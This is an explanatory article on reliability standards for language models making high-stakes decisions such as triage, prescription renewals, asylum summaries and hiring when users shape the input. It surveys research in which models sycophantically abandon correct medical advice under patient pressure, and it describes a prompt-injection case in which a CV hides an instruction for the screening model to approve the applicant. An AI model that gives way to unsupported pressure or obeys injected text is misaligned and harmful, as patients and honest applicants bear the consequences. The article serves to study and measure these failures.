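# Reliability standards for language models in high-stakes decisions when users shape the input

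## What is partial robustness, and why does it matter when users shape the input?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People and organisations now use these models to advise on, and sometimes make, high-stakes decisions, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or finances. The person affected often supplies most of the information the model uses, and wants a particular answer. User-influenced input is any text, file or claim reaching the model that someone with an interest in the outcome wrote, chose or framed. Models are partially robust, meaning they resist that influence only part of the time.

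In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man tells a health service's chat assistant that he has had a tight pain in his chest for half an hour and feels sweaty. The assistant tells him to call an ambulance. He replies that a friend who had the same thing last year thinks it is nothing. His condition has not changed, so the assistant should give the same advice. If it suggests waiting until morning instead, it has made a dangerous error on a case it had already got right.

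### How a model reads a case

The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any uploaded documents into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it, and repeats. Labels in the sequence mark who supplied each part, but the labels are tokens too. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, contrasts this with a database, whose engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, so it has to infer from wording and position whether a piece of text is a symptom, a friend's opinion or an order from the developer.

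Developers train models to make that distinction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level, so that the model can resolve conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user. David C describes this general kind of training as one attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard boundary. Ranking instructions also helps little with the friend's opinion, because that opinion isn't an instruction.

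Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the argument in mathematical form. Imagine an ideal detector that examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must tell whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each equally likely beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

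where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the two never overlap. At a distance of 0.9 the detector still errs 5% of the time. For single words some overlap is certain, because "help" starts out as the same string of numbers whoever typed it. For the later stages, after the model has mixed in the context, the paper assumes overlap and does not prove it, and that assumption carries much of the weight. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee; it predicts no failure rate for any actual model. And it exempts designs that enforce the separation from outside, for instance with a separate program that decides which actions to authorise.

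The missing boundary between pasted text and the user's own words causes mistakes even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text, asks for a revision and types a stray comment underneath. Every model worked the comment into some of its revisions, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. In one case, "I barely slept last night" became a mention of a sleepless night in a technical question. Putting markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers reduced both rates to zero, but ten of the 20 models still made the mistake, the worst of them in 12% of edits. Editing is very different from triage, but a patient who pastes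 a discharge letter and types a worry below it sends a message with the same structure.

### Four kinds of influence

Framing is tone, wording or incidental detail that should not change the decision. The man with chest pain might joke about his "dodgy ticker" or apologise for wasting everyone's time.

Pressure means pushing back, insisting, invoking authority or appealing to emotion without adding relevant evidence. The friend's opinion is an example. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 medical dialogues that build pressure in steps. The patient opens with a question that contains an unsafe belief, then appeals to personal experience, to friends and family, and to articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. Across the models they tested, unsafe agreement was far more common at the end of the dialogues than at the start.

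False facts are untrue statements that would matter if they were true, such as a claim that a clinic took a heart tracing this morning and found it normal. The model usually cannot check them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attached wrong answers to exam-style questions and varied where each answer seemed to come from. Most of the four models they tested were swayed nearly as much when a user merely said that a lookup tool had returned the answer as when the tool actually returned it.

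Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in their CV for the screening system to approve them.

Prompt injection normally implies that someone is trying to subvert the system, but framing and pressure do not. Frightened people play down symptoms and tired people insist, without meaning to defeat a safeguard. False facts can be deliberate or accidental, since patients both invent and misremember test results. A defence that looks only for malicious users will therefore miss many of these inputs. The categories also overlap. "My cousin is a cardiologist and she isn't worried" appeals to authority, but it is also some evidence if the cousin exists and has heard all the symptoms.

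### What "partial" means

A model is partially robust if it keeps the right decision under some attempts at influence but not others, or most of the time but not always. It might ignore the friend but change its decision because of the invented heart tracing. Or it might keep the right decision in nine runs of the same conversation and change it in the tenth, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random.

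Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness and consistency separately. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under ordinary ones, capped at 1. Outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$ averaged over tasks, where $p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in half of them scores 0. A task that fails every time scores 1, so high consistency does not imply high accuracy. The study leaves out deliberate attacks, but the distinction applies to those as well.

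Average accuracy can hide all of this. In the invented figures below, two models each decide 1,000 cases, and in 100 of them the patient pushes for the wrong decision.

| | Right without a push (900 cases) | Right with a push (100 cases) | Right overall (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Model B | 855 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 900 (90%) |

A buyer who saw only the last column would call the models equal, and one who tested only with neutral questions would choose Model B. Under pressure, Model B's failure rate (the share of trials with a wrong or unsafe decision) is 55%, compared with 10% for Model A. If the two groups of cases are equally hard, Model B's robustness score is 0.47. To check this, a tester needs a control condition that presents the same 100 cases without the pressure.

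*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with physicians on triage decisions. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original descriptions, compared with 90.5% for the physicians, but its score fell ten percentage points when the researchers made the patient's tone more emotional or colloquial. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the original descriptions but never lost more than four points.

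Average robustness across all cases matters less because people don't choose at random which decisions to challenge. They try to change the answers they dislike, including correct ones. They can also try repeatedly. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the decision, someone who tried ten would succeed about 40% of the time.

### The two-sided requirement

A good model changes its decision when the user supplies good evidence, and refusing to do so is overcorrection. In a variation of the case, the man first reports a mild ache after moving furniture, and the assistant suggests a routine appointment. Then he writes that the pain has spread to his jaw and left arm and that he is sweating. If the assistant keeps its first answer, a heart attack may go untreated. A test that counts only how often users shift the answer would score this mistake as a success.

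A decision should therefore stay fixed under irrelevant influence and change under relevant evidence. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, add that the size of the change should match the strength of the evidence. They had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, estimate from intensive-care records the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Strongly worse breathing measurements raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, and neutral information did not change it. But when they held the measurements fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate supplied with the case, from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points. That earlier figure stood in for the model's own previous assessment, so the experiment does not measure pressure from a user, but it does show that a model can respond properly to evidence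 and still be swayed by an opinion.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure this requirement with two rates: how often disagreement without evidence changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how often real evidence changes a wrong answer to a right one. In one of their examples, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then switches to poet when asked "are you sure?" In another, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects itself to Max Bruch after reading a reference note. Improving one rate often worsened the other. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to keep its answers when challenged on a fact-checking dataset, wrongful changes fell by 33 points, but warranted corrections also fell by about 50.

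Among newer and larger models, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 took up a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a source described as trustworthy made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5's low rates partly reflect good corrections that it turned down. These averages therefore don't show which model would be safer with patients. They also don't show that resisting misinformation is incompatible with accepting corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already reported training that made models do both.

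A harder problem is that a model cannot check which claims are true. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a friend's unsupported opinion justifies almost no change in the model's answer in the chest pain case. A reported normal heart tracing might justify some change if someone could confirm it. The need for confirmation is a reason to escalate the case, which means passing it to a qualified person instead of deciding it.

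### Why models lean towards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour the user's stated view or wish over accuracy. It comes partly from training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts which answer people prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. If people like being agreed with, this training rewards agreement. As evidence that they do, Cheng (2025) reported that participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were keener to return to the models that gave them. That paper is an early version of the study that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

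Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes the tendency stronger. In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the training. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing answers carry twice the average weight of correcting ones. After training, the share rises to $0.4/(0.4+0.8)$, or one third. The researchers scored both kinds of answer with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a false belief. Correcting answers scored higher on most of the others, and on those prompts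 selecting answers by reward made sycophancy rarer.

Seeking approval may only partly explain why models defer to users' false claims. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. This result fits better with models giving the user's words too much weight as evidence than with models trying to please their reader, though training on approval could well have strengthened the tendency to overweight those words. The distinction affects the remedy, because instructions aimed only at deference to users also made the models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

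### What a reliability standard contains

A reliability standard sets a limit on failures under stated conditions and specifies the evidence needed to show that a system meets it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means something only if it defines failure, describes the operating conditions and comes with documented evidence. A standard for user-influenced input therefore specifies the decision, the conditions, the limit on failures and the evidence.

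For the chest pain assistant, the decision is whether to send an adult to emergency care, and the standard must specify which wrong answers count as failures. The conditions cover who writes to the assistant, which kinds of influence they use and for how many messages. The limit sets a maximum failure rate and specifies whether it applies to answers or conversations, because one bad answer in a hundred is not the same rate as one bad conversation in a hundred. The evidence would be test cases for which physicians have agreed on the decision, each run with the influence and in a control condition, on the exact system that patients will use. Pan and colleagues note that changing the model, prompt or tools can invalidate earlier results, so the affected parts need testing again.

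They also count passing a case to a person as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. That seems right for a patient whose heart tracing nobody can confirm. But the standard then also needs to limit unnecessary escalation, or a model could meet it by sending every patient to a nurse.

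## Where do language models make or shape such decisions?

Language models now advise patients and doctors, process prescriptions, summarise asylum interviews and draft rulings in building disputes. The same failure rate can be harmless in one of these uses and disastrous in another. The difference depends mostly on who writes the input, what that person stands to gain, whether anyone can check the claims against records, whether a human reviews the result before it takes effect, and whether an error can be reversed.

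### Health advice to the public

Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a weekly figure of more than 300 million. The two figures don't show growth because one is daily and the other weekly.

The best evidence on what people ask comes from Microsoft. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, *Nature Health*, April 2026) examines a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot assistant from January 2026. A language model summarised the conversations and sorted them by purpose. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms, test results or conditions, and about a third of the symptom questions were about something new or unexpected. Another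 40% asked for general information, such as how a drug works. Some of those users probably had a personal worry they didn't mention, so the researchers treat one in five as a minimum. The researchers could not see what users did next, so the study measures how often people seek this kind of advice but not how often it harms them.

They found that in one in seven of the personal conversations, the user was asking about someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. That user reports symptoms second-hand, and any harm falls on a person who isn't in the conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about another person's healthcare. They also found that questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. OpenAI's *AI as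 a Healthcare Ally* (2026) similarly reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, when a worried user has fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

The only thing most of these users could gain from a wrong answer is reassurance. The man with chest pain would like to hear that he can stay at home. The assistant usually has only his description of his symptoms, although since July some Americans have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT. Those records could confirm an old diagnosis, but not this morning's heart tracing if the clinic that took it isn't linked or hasn't uploaded it yet.

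Some users do want something from a third party, such as a health insurer. The same OpenAI report puts messages about health insurance at nearly two million a week, and Axios mentions people who use ChatGPT to appeal denied claims. In those appeals, the model helps write the input to someone else's decision.

People in crisis also use these assistants. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. A later update, described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026),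 is meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up over several messages, none of which may look alarming alone. The company can add crisis numbers and, for users who choose one, a trusted contact. But nobody checks a reply before the user reads it, and no record can show whether a person who says they are fine is telling the truth.

### Prescriptions

Utah grants companies temporary relief from state rules so they can try out AI under supervision. Its agreement with the company Doctronic covers renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The agreement excludes controlled drugs, new prescriptions and changes to treatment, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

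The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the steps that the patient and the software follow. A patient opens an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of an old prescription label or the pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a US network for prescription records. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a licensed clinician. After those checks, the assistant asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, whether it has caused side effects and what else the patient takes.

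The system can check the name, drug and dose against records, but it depends on the patient to report side effects. A patient who wants the tablets without an appointment has a reason not to mention dizziness.

The pilot's early results have the same limitation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, given what the AI had gathered. Doctors thought 31% of the system's clinical escalations were overly cautious. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic. A more serious problem with treating these figures as measures of accuracy is that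 if a patient hid a side effect, the doctor read the same incomplete history as the model and would probably have approved the same renewal.

Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called in April for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that refills without a proper assessment could leave patients on poor treatment for months or years. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor reviews every refill in the first phase and that conflicting information must go to a person. That answers the objection only during the first phase, because doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon, but that doctors were still reviewing the orders seven months after the partnership began.

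In October Utah approved what Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes as the first AI pilot to write initial prescriptions as well as renewals. Nolla Health, the company running it, treats acne. Its system uses photographs of the face and structured medical questions to choose from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It offers only creams and other topical products, and excludes severe acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that a doctor reviews a weekly sample. The photographs give the system some evidence beyond the patient's description, though they can't show an allergy or a pregnancy. Utah has also approved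 a refill service from August AI, but the service had not started by early October.

### Doctors' questions

Doctors are heavy users too. OpenEvidence, a chat assistant for clinicians, handled about 18 million consultations in December 2025, up from about three million a month a year earlier, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence releases AI-integrated dialer feature to expand its reach with clinicians*. The company also estimates that more than 40% of US physicians use it daily. By June, The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026) put the monthly total at 30 million. Hospitals can also buy systems that take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) introduces agents that operate healthcare software.

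A doctor who consults a language model normally wants the correct answer, can check the patient's chart and decides what to do with the response. Even in these favourable conditions, the doctor's question can still shape the answer, because it may include the patient's version of events and the doctor's own first guess. When the answer simply repeats that guess, the doctor has little reason to look again, and the patient bears the consequences without having seen the exchange.

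### Asylum claims and legal disputes

The UK Home Office uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search and summarise policy information about applicants' countries. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that both run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and that the search tool came into full use in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. In *Asylum*, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence.

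A summary can still affect the decision if it omits an important part of the interview. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of both tools from 2024, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that nearly one in ten of the summaries had serious flaws. The immigration-law site EIN reported that quicker review of the transcripts saved an average of 23 minutes per case. If caseworkers save that time by reading the transcript less closely, they are less likely to notice what the summary omits. These problems can arise even when the applicant is honest. But an applicant's account is often the main evidence, and few people who flee a country bring records that could confirm it.

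In legal disputes, two parties with opposing interests supply the input. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties submit their documents and correct the model's summaries. The model then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator checks and, if necessary, revises (Mayer Brown, *AI arbitrators have now arrived*, 2025). Each party therefore has a strong incentive to expose the other's false statements, whereas nobody has that role when a patient asks for a prescription.

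Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the service had produced no award by March 2026 and that the association expected to extend it to other kinds of case later in the year. Participation is voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes doubts about whether US courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

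### Jobs, loans, benefits and refunds

The same five questions apply to decisions about work and money. The following cases are hypothetical, but they need no technology beyond what the services above already use.

An employer uses a model to rank 500 job applications and reads only the top 20. Applicants write their own CVs, and the employer will probably confirm degrees and previous jobs only for the people it interviews. A hidden instruction in a CV, like the one in the National Cyber Security Centre's example, could therefore lift a weak candidate onto the shortlist and push a better one off it. Human review doesn't help the displaced applicant, because the employer never reads that application.

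A lender can check income against payslips and past debts against a credit file, but a borrower's explanation that a missed payment was a one-off is harder to verify. Similarly, an insurer can confirm an invoice but may struggle to confirm an account of an accident that nobody else saw. In a claim for disability benefit, tax records show earnings but give little evidence of how far the claimant can walk on a bad day. If the agency wrongly refuses the claim, it can pay the arrears later, but the claimant may have lost their home by then.

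In a low-stakes case, a shop lets an agent refund purchases of up to £30. A customer says the parcel never came, which the courier's tracking data may or may not support, and the agent pays immediately. The shop can absorb an occasional loss and block an account that claims too often. If the shop removed the cap and let the agent send money to any bank account, one successful deception could cost it far more than it could recover.

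### Why the same failure rate can be acceptable or not

The table gives the answers for each use. The last four rows describe the hypothetical systems.

| Use | Who writes the input | What they stand to gain | Can records check the claims? | Does a person review the result first? | Is an error reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice (ChatGPT, Copilot) | Patient, or a relative | Reassurance | Rarely | No | Often, but not after a missed emergency |
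| Conversations in crisis (ChatGPT) | Person in distress | Comfort, or agreement with a dangerous belief | No | No | Not after a death |
| Prescription renewals (Doctronic, first phase) | Patient | The drug without an appointment | Drug and dose, yes; side effects, no | Yes, a doctor | Usually, once someone notices |
| First acne prescriptions (Nolla) | Patient | Treatment without an appointment | Photographs show the skin but not the medical history | For the first 100 patients | Usually |
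| Doctors' questions (OpenEvidence) | Doctor | A correct answer, or support for a first guess | Largely, in the patient's chart | Yes, the doctor who asked | Depends on the treatment |
| Asylum interview summaries (Home Office) | Applicant, through an interview | Protection | Seldom | Yes, a caseworker | On appeal, but perhaps not after removal |
| Construction disputes (American Arbitration Association) | Both parties | Money | Largely, and the opponent can object | Yes, an arbitrator | Rarely; courts set aside few awards |
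| Job applications | Applicant | A job | Partly, and often late | Only for the shortlist | Rarely, once someone else has the job |
| Loans and insurance claims | Borrower or policyholder | Money | Partly | For large sums | Usually, at a cost |
| Disability benefits | Claimant | Income | Earnings, yes; daily difficulties, partly | Depends on the agency | The money, yes; the months without it, no |
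| Refunds up to £30 | Customer | A small sum | Yes, delivery data | No | The shop can absorb it |

Suppose each system makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases. For the shop, 10,000 refund requests would produce 100 errors, and the loss would be at most £3,000 even if every error favoured the customer. The shop might reasonably accept that loss to avoid paying staff to read every request. If 1% of the 1.2 million people whose conversations contain signs of suicidal planning each week received a dangerous reply, 12,000 people would be affected. The refund agent and the crisis assistant have the same answer in the review column, but they differ in the harm one error causes and the chance of putting it right.

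For prescriptions, the number of errors that reach patients also depends on how many cases doctors review. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong recommendations in 10,000 renewals, and a doctor who looks at a case catches nine errors in ten. If doctors review every case, ten errors reach patients. If they review a random 10%, they see about ten of the 100 errors and catch nine, so 91 reach patients. The model's failure rate is the same in both phases, but about nine times as many patients are affected.

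Even the figure of ten may be too hopeful, because it holds only if the doctor can see the mistake. A doctor can spot a dangerous combination of two listed drugs. But if the patient left one of them off the list and it appears in no record, the doctor is no more likely than the model to catch the problem. Review therefore protects much better against mistakes in the model's reasoning than against false facts that the reviewer can't check, so the columns on records and on review need to be read together.

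Nolla's pilot shows how these factors can justify looser supervision. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's figure that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so they disagree with less than 4%. Some of those disagreements will be matters of taste. That rate could well be acceptable for a cream from a short approved list, with a doctor reviewing the decisions each day. In asylum work, it would be alarming if 4% of summaries omitted a decisive fact, even with a caseworker reading every file, because a tired caseworker could miss the omission and someone could be sent back to persecution.

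Reversing an error also depends on somebody noticing it. After a wrong 90-day renewal, the patient may give the same incomplete answers at the next one, with the same result. Doctronic's agreement limits the number of renewals for each drug, but a series of short renewals could still add up to the months or years of poor treatment that the medical board feared.

### Advising a person and judging their claim

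When a model advises the person who wrote the input, that person usually bears the harm of a wrong answer. The man with chest pain wants to hear that he is fine, but he wants even more to survive, so a good assistant can explain why he should call an ambulance. When a model judges a claim, the person who wrote the input can benefit from a wrong decision that harms someone else, as when the job applicant with the hidden instruction is chosen over a better candidate.

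Few patients asking a model for advice try ten wordings to see which one works, but people applying for money or a job have good reason to experiment and share what they learn. Once a successful phrase spreads among applicants, failures that used to be occasional can become frequent. A failure rate measured in ordinary conversations may therefore be reasonably accurate for a model that advises users but far too low for one that judges their applications.

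An adult who argues an assistant into agreement has accepted the risk only if he understands the danger and chooses it anyway. The man who repeats his friend's opinion doesn't understand the danger, which is why he asked. If the assistant gives way, it withholds the information he needs to make a real choice, so his arguing doesn't justify holding advisers to a lower standard.

Judging does not always call for a stricter limit than advising, since a mistaken £30 refund matters less than a missed heart attack. A model that judges claims can also harm honest claimants by disbelieving them. A benefits system built to resist every unverified statement would stop some fraud, but it would also refuse people whose pain does not show up in any record. A model that advises can often avoid this dilemma by explaining what would change its advice and where to get a test, whereas one that judges has to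 accept the claim, reject it or pass it to someone else.

Language models decide on some users' requests and advise other users, and the person harmed by a mistake may be the user or someone else. Doctronic's system judges patients' requests for prescription renewals, and a patient who talks it into a bad renewal is the one who takes the pills. OpenEvidence advises doctors, but their patients bear the harm of bad advice. A father who tells ChatGPT that his daughter's fever is probably nothing is also asking for advice, and may sincerely want the best for her, but if ChatGPT agrees too readily, she goes untreated.

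## How often do models give way when a user pushes back?

How often models give way varies widely between tests, from almost never to almost always. In one test of medical advice, 87% of conversations contained at least one answer that supported the patient's unsafe belief. In a test of warnings about investment fraud, fewer than three replies in 1,000 reversed the model's original advice.

The earliest tests used very mild pressure. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Laban and colleagues let a model answer a question and then asked "Are you sure?" Averaged over ten models and seven tasks, 46% of answers changed, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), and Joy and Farhan add that accuracy fell by 17%. SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, used stronger rebuttals on mathematics and medical questions. Models gave way in 58.19% of cases, a figure that combines "regressive"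 changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, with "progressive" changes, from wrong to right. Only 14.66% of cases were regressive, so the often-quoted 58.19% is not a failure rate. Once a model had given way, it continued to do so 78.5% of the time. These figures describe models from before 2025 and are out of date, although *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses SycEval's regressive measure.

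### Five messages from a patient

MedPRESS, which Joy and Farhan published in August 2026, gives the most detailed account of how patients' pressure works. It covers 60 topics on which public health guidance is clear, such as not taking antibiotics for a viral infection and not delaying care for symptoms of a stroke. Each topic has ten versions, which makes 600 dialogues, divided equally into three groups: requests for medication or treatment, care at home, and symptoms that may need urgent attention. A physician checked the correct advice for every case.

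Joy and Farhan ran 20 model configurations through all the dialogues under four sets of instructions, which produced 48,000 conversations and 240,000 answers. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each answer safe, unsafe or ambiguous. An answer that gave sensible warnings but still supported the unsafe belief counted as unsafe. Two people also labelled 100 of the conversations, and average agreement among the two people and the model was 92.5%.

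| Message | What the patient does | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the situation and mentions the unsafe belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Argues from personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Reports that friends and family find the advice excessive | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement and calls further refusal evasive | 75.7% |

The models could usually give the right advice, since 84.3% of their first answers were clearly safe. But 53.2% of conversations first went wrong at the second message, in which the patient added only that they had done the same thing before without harm. That is poor evidence, because most people who take a small risk once are not harmed.

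The drop in unsafe answers at the third message is misleading, since 46.3% of answers were now ambiguous, often because they mentioned a risk without rejecting the patient's belief. In the chest pain example, a vague reply to the friend's opinion could leave the man at home, just as a wrong one could.

Models also went back and forth, which matters because a patient looking for permission may act on a single unsafe answer. In 18.3% of conversations, the model first avoided unsafe agreement, then agreed, backed away, and agreed again in both remaining answers. *Study*, a University of Arizona news release by Kelley, describes the same wavering in an experiment on seven older models, nearly all from 2024 or before. Some of them alternately accepted and rejected a single false statement.

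Across all five messages, 50.5% of answers were unsafe, and 86.8% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. Conversations about possibly urgent symptoms had the highest failure rate, at 91.0%, compared with 82.1% for medication requests.

Unsafe agreement ranged from 21.9% of answers and 50.3% of conversations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini to 67.9% and 99.9% for Google's small Gemma-3-4B. Newer models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, agreed unsafely in 94.7% of conversations, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, did so in 63.5%. But Llama's figure makes it look safer than it was, because another 36.3% of its answers were ambiguous and only 29.0% were clearly safe, compared with 74.7% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Only two of the 20 configurations were proprietary, and many were small or dated from 2024, so the overall averages are a poor guide to the assistants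 that most patients use.

Two of the four sets of instructions told the model to ignore the user's further comments, opinions and corrections and to trust its own medical knowledge. These instructions reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of answers, and from 92.9% to 77.8% of conversations. Giving the model the persona of an independent thinker called Andrew had almost no effect.

None of the 600 dialogues gives the model a good reason to change its advice, so MedPRESS can't show whether the instruction to resist also makes the model stick to its advice when it should change it.

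Extra reasoning before each answer delayed unsafe answers in some models. With high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went an average of 1.80 more messages before its first unsafe answer. The gain was 0.43 messages for Qwen3-4B and 0.27 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini gave its first unsafe answer 0.41 messages sooner than the ordinary version.

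Because the patient's messages always escalate in the same order, Joy and Farhan repeated the test on six models with the four pressure messages shuffled. GPT-5.4-Mini's failure rate fell to 42.3% of conversations, but the other five models still failed in 82.6% to 97.4%. MedPRESS has no control condition in which the patient sends four neutral follow-up messages, so some of the decline could come from the length of the conversation alone. Length probably explains little of it, though, since the biggest drop came at the second message, when the conversation was still short.

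### Demanding patients and senior doctors

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated patient who could respond to the model, unlike the scripted patient in MedPRESS. Gemini 2.5 Flash played an emergency department patient who wanted a treatment or test that guidelines advise against: opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or a CT scan for an ordinary migraine. Nineteen models played the doctor, each with the relevant guideline in its instructions. Each model had 75 conversations of ten exchanges, for a total of 1,425 conversations.

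The tests took place in October 2025, so even the newest of these models are now more than a year old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are obsolete. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in to the patient every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, although with only 75 conversations each, the 95% confidence interval for their rate extends to 4.9%. Six models gave in more than half the time, and seven did so less than 10% of the time. Two physicians reviewed 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the automated judges on whether the model had given in.

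GPT-5 gave in 17.3% of the time, always to requests for a CT scan. It refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52% of the headache conversations. Testing only the opioid and antibiotic requests would have revealed no failures. Across all the models, users obtained the scan most often (44.0%) and opioids least often (27.2%). Peng and colleagues suggest this is because addiction and overdose are vivid dangers in the text models learn from, whereas the harms of an unnecessary scan are diffuse and distant.

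The type of argument the patient used made little difference, far less than which model played the doctor. Fear, stories about other people, insistence, confident assumption and claims about published studies each succeeded between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

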